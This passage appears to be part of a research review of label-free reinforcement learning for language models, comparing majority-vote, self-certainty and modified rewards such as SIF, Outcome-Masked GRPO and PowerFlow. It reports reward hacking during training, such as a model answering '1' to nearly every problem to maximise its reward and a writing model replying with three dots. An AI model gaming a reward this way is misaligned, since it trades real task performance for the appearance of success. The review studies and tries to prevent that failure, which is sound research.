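Some wrong majority answers would become right by chance in a new set of samples. To estimate how often, Wilson and colleagues compared two halves of the samples from the trained model and found that 4 of 55 wrong majorities (7%) became right. The repair rate of 20% is nearly three times as high, but with so few problems the chance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%. The rise in majority accuracy on the hardest problems, from 50.3% to 58.5%, is better evidence of an overall improvement. The 95% interval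 for that gain is 3 to 14 points.

Gold rewards did more to correct majority answers. The table shows the results on all of MATH500 after 20 steps.

| | Majority-vote rewards | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-response accuracy | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority accuracy over 64 responses, from 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Majority-vote rewards produced about 90% of the gain in single-response accuracy that gold rewards did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. They therefore mostly sharpened the model, making it give its majority answer more often. On the hardest problems, single-response accuracy reached 37.4%, well below the starting model's majority accuracy of 50.3%. The experiment reproduces the change in majority answers needed to explain the TTRL puzzle, but not TTRL's rise above the starting model's majority accuracy.

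The gap between the two rewards also appeared earlier, in two runs with each reward, when average majority accuracy on the hardest problems after ten steps was 59.0% with gold rewards and 54.1% with majority voting. Wilson and colleagues describe the gap as comparable to the variation between runs, but by their own figures, runs with the same reward differed by only about one point on this measure. Pass@64 was about the same for both rewards, so neither gave the model a clear advantage in the range of problems it could solve. Doubling the batch for majority voting didn't close the gap, so random misdirection within each batch is probably not the cause.

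Another comparison supports Zuo and colleagues' emphasis on repeated voting. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the current model's responses with majority answers from the frozen starting model. These old labels were almost as accurate as new ones (33% against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the new labels.

### Where the prompt-level theory still holds

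He and colleagues' convergence theorem describes a prompt that the model trains on repeatedly, whereas the repairs occurred on problems outside the training set, so the two don't conflict here. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, the model settled on wrong answers to those problems while its scores on AIME and AMC rose. The theorem explains the wrong answers, and shared gradients may explain the higher scores.

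The theorem's effect is visible even in Wilson and colleagues' short run. As the model became more certain, including of wrong answers, the gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy on the training prompts grew from 0.09 to 0.15. In the gold run, the gap stayed near 0.09.

Repeated training makes this worse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual problems followed through TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems lost accuracy and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The model rarely recovered once a wrong answer became dominant.

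These two percentages don't fairly compare gains and losses, because a problem that went from sometimes right to always right doesn't count as learned. The differences between models are more informative. On MATH500, 53.8% of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Wilson and colleagues trained only the base version of Qwen3-4B, so their runs may have tested majority voting under unusually favorable conditions.

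Lin and colleagues' results may also help explain the TTRL puzzle. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only 0.4% of problems counted as learned. A gain of 36 points can therefore come almost entirely from problems the model could already solve. The same may be true of the rise in majority accuracy that Zuo and colleagues found, if training mainly helped correct solutions finish within the length limit.

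Hwang and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so finishing and formatting played no part. Shared parameters still affected which of two close answers became the majority answer. Either answer could be the right one, so this effect does not by itself make a model more accurate.

### From one update to a long run

A run can end badly even if an early update agrees with gold, because small errors accumulate and the model changes. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from steps 3 to 11 of the majority-vote run. If the errors were unrelated, their sum should have grown roughly as the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. It grew slightly faster, with an exponent of 0.59, compared with 0.54 after randomly reversing the errors. The sum of the gold updates grew faster still, with an exponent of 0.76, so the accumulated error shrank relative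 to the signal over these nine steps.

Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps of two updates each and never used a problem twice, while SRT's accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps. In the majority-vote run, entropy rose sharply after step 15. The measurements at step 20 come from this phase, but Wilson and colleagues don't analyze it. At step 10, even gold updates agreed so poorly with one another that the corrected cosine was too unstable to report. A second run showed the same dip in agreement, which remains unexplained.

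In Ding's model of collapse, errors that cancel at first can later point in the same direction, so gradients measured early might show no common error even in a run where the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also argues that majority voting and shared parameters together push a model toward one answer for every input.

In Ding's theory, shared parameters can also protect a model from collapse. If making the model more certain on one problem also makes it more certain of its existing answers to others, all the answers may settle before a common one takes over. When this effect is strong enough, the model doesn't collapse, however many problems it trains on. In some of Ding's small Transformers, however, training quickly weakened the effect. Measurements taken before training indicated almost no risk of collapse for one network, but 17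 of its 42 runs collapsed.

The gradient measurements therefore can't show that majority voting is safe over a long run, even for the models on which its first updates match gold. A stronger test would keep measuring the errors until accuracy collapses. If Wilson and colleagues are right about what makes wrong labels harmful, the errors should start to point in the same direction before accuracy falls.

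## Modified rewards that aim to prevent collapse

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by changing which responses earn a reward, which tokens the update applies to, or what distribution the model is trained toward. A convincing test trains the same model separately with the modified reward and an ordinary one, and continues until the model trained with the ordinary reward collapses.

### Requiring certainty across a whole response

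Intuitor averages self-certainty over a response, so a few very certain passages can make up for many uncertain ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, from October 2026, replaces the average with a series of comparisons. Its method, SIF, works as follows for eight responses to one problem:

1. Sort the tokens of each response from most to least certain, and average their self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens spread evenly over the sorted list.
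2. Count one response as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.

Responses shorter than 550 tokens are excluded, and a group whose rewards are all equal causes no update. In a group of eight responses, a winner has to beat at least six of the other seven. The eight-window rule prevents cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a group can have at most two winners.

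The researchers trained three models on MATH for one pass of 115 steps, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.005$. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. SIF's scores come from the end of training, while each other method's scores come from the checkpoint that did best on MATH test problems.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
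| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models and beat gold rewards on both Qwen models. However, Qwen3-1.7B's GSM8K score fell from 88.1% to 83.6%.

SIF also lasted longer than the ordinary reward. Intuitor's accuracy on MATH with Qwen3-1.7B fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80. With SIF, accuracy on the training problems fell only from 75.2% in the middle of the run to 71.1% at the end. Still, accuracy had begun to decline, and a run of 115 steps is too short to show whether SIF removes the collapse or delays it.

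The size of the contrast is also uncertain. In other tables in the paper, Intuitor's final accuracy is 62.7% in validation and 24.6% on training problems, perhaps because those tables describe different runs. Some of the failures may also be unfinished responses. In one example, the collapsed Intuitor model writes a coherent but wrong solution of 3,641 tokens, which exceeds the 3,072-token limit used in validation.

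In one control for SIF, rewarding the two responses with the highest average self-certainty gave a score of 75.9% at step 20 but 6.1% at the end. In the others, keeping Intuitor's reward but randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of responses gave final scores of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%. These results suggest that neither binary rewards nor smaller updates explain SIF's stability, although the researchers ran each control only once.

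The ten windows look less important in a separate experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B on test questions for 40 steps. One variant dropped the windows and compared average self-certainty instead, which with eight responses is the same as rewarding the top two. It averaged 46.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for full SIF and 42.7% for Intuitor. The windows seem to matter only in the longer run on MATH, where the top-two rule collapsed.

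The paper also gives a small theoretical example of why an early gain is weak evidence of the final result. A model chooses among three kinds of response with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Certainty is highest for the rarest kind and lowest for the most common, but only the kind with probability 0.19 is correct. Training on average self-certainty first moves probability away from the most common kind, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.19 to 0.52. It then moves nearly all the probability to the rarest kind, and the chance of a correct answer falls to zero.

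### Leaving the answer out of the update

Majority voting collapses when a model learns to give one answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (August 2026) introduces Outcome-Masked GRPO, which aims to block the most direct way of learning this. The method still computes rewards from the answers, but the update skips the tokens inside the answer box. Training can then make the reasoning that led to a popular answer more likely but cannot directly reinforce the answer.

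The method also gives each response a reward equal to its answer's share of the votes, as in EMPO, plus 1 for having a readable answer box. To add votes, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair. Eight responses form 56 ordered pairs, so this raises the number of votes from 8 to 64 without generating more long solutions. The comparisons lengthened a training step from 38 seconds to 59.

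The main runs lasted six passes over the MATH training problems, or 348 steps. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. For each baseline that collapsed, the score again comes from its best checkpoint.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
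| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Token entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Outcome-Masked GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Gold rewards | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Outcome-Masked GRPO beats a majority-vote run stopped at the right moment by a modest 0.3 to 2.6 points. Its larger advantage is that stopping no longer has to be timed this way. In a run of ten passes, about 580 steps, majority voting and self-certainty both collapsed, while Outcome-Masked GRPO performed close to training on gold rewards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with majority voting ended up answering "1" to practically every problem. Its reward rose to 1.996 out of 2, while its accuracy fell to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer is 1.

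Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the researchers removed the mask but kept the other changes, and the collapse returned. In the second, they let part of the reward reach the answer tokens. Training remained stable at a quarter of the normal strength, but accuracy declined slowly at half strength and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This graded response is better evidence than a single comparison because it ties the failure to the one thing that varied.

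The mask still helped with a larger starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Majority voting without the mask peaked at 79.8% on MATH and fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes, while the masked version peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

The paper's proof that masking prevents collapse is weaker evidence than these experiments. The paper argues that a model could still reach agreement by changing its reasoning, but that this would incur a large KL penalty because reasoning is long. However, a model could change only a few tokens by writing the popular answer in the last sentence before the box. The answer also still depends on shared parameters, which training can change despite the mask. Outcome-Masked GRPO therefore prevented collapse in the training runs tested, but the proof does not guarantee that it would do so in longer runs.

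The model's responses became less varied even though training was stable. In a test-time experiment, the researchers trained on each benchmark's own questions for 30 passes. They report one average that combines single-response accuracy with the chance of at least one success in 4 to 16 attempts. The two measures are clearer when averaged separately over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Before | Majority vote | Outcome-Masked GRPO |
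|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | One response | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| | Several attempts | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | One response | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| | Several attempts | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One response | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| | Several attempts | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, masking made no difference to single responses, and its whole advantage came from preserving answers that majority voting had eliminated. On two of the three models, the chance of success within several attempts still ended below its starting level, which is a milder form of the pattern that sharpening produces.

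The paper also tracks 3,795 problem samples that the weaker models at first failed in all eight attempts. By the end of training, the models had solved about 65% of them at least once. This may reflect new abilities, but a cumulative count also rises when a model gets more attempts at the same problems.

Masking can also help where there is no vote. The researchers rewarded low-entropy answers on WritingBench, a set of open-ended writing tasks. Without a mask, the model learned to answer nearly every request with three dots. With the mask, its score fell at first, then recovered.

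### Matching a fixed distribution

SIF and Outcome-Masked GRPO still reward some responses over others at every step, so neither has a natural stopping point. PowerFlow, which Chen and colleagues presented in March 2026, trains toward a definite target, a power distribution of the starting model with exponent $\alpha$. An exponent above 1 sharpens that model's distribution, and one below 1 flattens it.

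For a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the loss is

$$\left(\log Z'(q) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid q)^{\alpha}}\right)^2$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen starting model and $Z'(q)$ is a number that a small added network learns for each prompt. The loss is zero when the policy matches the target. If a response becomes more probable than the target allows, the loss pushes it back down, which ordinary rewards never do. A frozen scorer alone would not achieve this, since Intuitor's model learned to exploit one within about 100 updates.

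The factor $Z'(q)$ corrects for response length. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −20 and one of 400 tokens has −40. The shorter one is already $e^{20}$ times as probable, and raising both probabilities to the power $\alpha=4$ increases the ratio to $e^{80}$. PowerFlow's target then divides each result by $Z'(q)^{|y|}$. If $\log Z'(q)$ were about −0.27, the two responses would become about equally probable. The correction doesn't change the order of responses of equal length. Chen and colleagues found that about 91% of pairs with different lengths also kept their order in one trained model.

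They used $\alpha=4$ for base models, trained on 18,000 mathematics questions, and penalized responses without an answer box. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Lower sampling temperature, no training | 30.8 | 35.9 |
| Training on answer format only | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| EMPO | 32.5 | 40.9 |
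| TTRL | — | 41.2 |
| PowerFlow | 34.3 | 42.2 |
| Gold rewards | 32.8 | 42.4 |

PowerFlow roughly matches gold rewards, but simpler methods reproduce most of its gain. Training the model only to put its answer in a box gives about two thirds of the gain on both models. Lowering the temperature, which requires no training, gives 74% of it on the smaller model and 64% on the larger one. On the 7B model, a slow procedure that samples directly from the power distribution scores 39.8%, which captures 86% of the gain. These results fit PowerFlow's aim of sharpening the model. On OlympiadBench, the untrained model matches or overtakes PowerFlow as the number of attempts rises toward 256.

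PowerFlow's length correction is essential. Without it, responses shrank until accuracy was close to zero, and adding the format penalty raised average accuracy only to 14.3%. Versions that averaged log-probability over tokens improved at first, then declined as the model filled its responses with repetitive text. PowerFlow kept response length and accuracy steady over the same period.

This shows that PowerFlow avoids the failures of closely related objectives, but not that it outlasts majority voting or self-certainty, because Chen and colleagues took their EMPO, TTRL and Intuitor models from public releases instead of training them side by side. A fixed target is still the best theoretical reason to expect that a modified reward could remove collapse altogether. But the target can be a poor one. If the starting model's most likely answer is wrong, matching the target perfectly will usually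 make that answer even more likely.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 does the opposite and flattens the model's output distribution. Chen and colleagues did this to four instruction-tuned models and tested them on writing poems, stories and jokes. The outputs became more varied, and another language model rated their quality slightly higher.

### Paraphrases, novelty and early warnings

Co-Reward, also called Co-rewarding, adds a vote on a paraphrase of each question. In the version that *Don't Peek at the Answer* tests, the winning answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. Co-Reward averaged 34.7% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two points above ordinary majority voting, but did slightly worse than majority voting on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (30.5%) and Qwen2.5-7B (41.3%). It also failed in the run of ten passes, though its entropy rose instead of vanishing as it did under majority voting. Paraphrasing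 may delay collapse, but it did not prevent it, and a common answer such as "1" can still win both votes.

EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025), tries to keep responses varied by adding a reward for reasoning that differs from the other responses in the group. The majority vote still decides which answers count as right. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with EVOL-RL on AIME 2024 questions, had a pass@1 of 16.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for TTRL. Its pass@16 was 37.9%, compared with 18.5%, a difference of about six questions. The added reward can preserve different ways of reaching an answer, but it can't correct a wrong majority vote, because a new argument for the majority's answer still gets a higher reward than a sound argument for the right one.

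Another approach is to catch wrong majorities early. Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL and call the period when the right answer is at risk of disappearing the correct-answer extinction window. When the right answer has a probability of 0.3, a group of eight rollouts includes it 94% of the time. At 0.01, a group includes it only 8% of the time, so training rarely has a chance to reward it. A warning before that point could stop training on the problem and preserve the right answer, but it would not reveal which answer is right or correct the reward.

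### Letting the model check its own arithmetic

He et al. tested a reward based on self-checking in the Countdown game, where a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model proposes an equation and then checks its own arithmetic, and the result of the check becomes the reward. Accuracy kept improving with this reward but not with an entropy reward.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. The reward would be external if a calculator did the checking, as it is with a proof checker. But if the model itself does the checking, the method is a form of self-grading and counts as RLIF.

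The check works because a Countdown problem includes a test for a correct answer, so a model that can do simple arithmetic can recognize a correct answer without having seen one. A certainty reward does not use that test. Most mathematics problems have no similar test, because checking a proof or a long calculation can be as hard as producing it. The experiment therefore supports self-checking for puzzles whose answers are easy to check, but provides little evidence about whether it would prevent collapse on a dataset such as DAPO.

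### Rewards for search agents

Some models answer a question by searching for documents over several turns. An ordinary agreement reward gives every turn the same credit, including searches that found nothing. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, give each turn its own reward. They sample four attempts at a question, group the final answers by meaning, and give each group $c$ a weight $w(c)$ that depends on its share of the attempts and on how well the retrieved documents support it. The reward for turn $t$ is

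$$r_t = w(c)\big[\log p(c\mid \text{turns } 1 \text{ to } t) - \log p(c\mid \text{turns } 1 \text{ to } t-1)\big]$$

where $c$ is the group that this attempt's final answer belongs to, and $p(c)$ is the average probability that the model gives to a few answers from that group. A turn earns credit by making the eventual answer more probable. The last turn also earns a bonus that grows with $w(c)$.

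In one of the paper's examples, the model must find the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The first search identifies the husband but also returns an unrelated biography, and the probability of the final answer falls from 0.147 to 0.019, giving that turn a reward of −1.45. The second search finds the date, but its reward is only 0.20, while the reward for the turn in which the model writes the answer is 2.79. The first search was therefore penalized most heavily even though it was necessary. Each turn's advantage also includes the rewards of later turns, which may make up for the penalty, but the example shows that a change in probability is a rough measure of usefulness.

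This method is only partly RLIF, because the retrieved documents contain information that the model may lack and a separate language model judges whether they support an answer. With the paper's settings, this evidence can change the ratio between two groups of attempts by a factor of at most $e$ (about 2.72), so strong evidence could overturn a vote of two to one but not three to one.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 300 steps and measured how often the models' answers exactly matched the reference answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

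| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| EMPO | 35.3 | 37.7 |
| Self-Induced Outcome Potential | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Gold rewards for the final answer | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| Gold rewards for each turn | 36.9 | 40.1 |

The average gain over EMPO is about one point. The largest gain is on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. The 4B model scored 36.7% on it, compared with 30.1% for EMPO. Giving all turns the same advantage lowered the 4B average to 35.1%, so most of the average gain seems to come from giving turns separate advantages.

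Hu and colleagues don't report that TTRL or EMPO collapsed within the same 300 steps, so their experiment doesn't test whether the method prevents collapse. The agent ended up with shorter responses and lower entropy than with either of those rewards. Hu and colleagues interpret this as less wasted searching, and the scores so far support that interpretation. But in the programming runs of Jin and colleagues, shorter responses and lower entropy came before a loss of accuracy, so it would take a longer run to distinguish efficiency from the start of a collapse.
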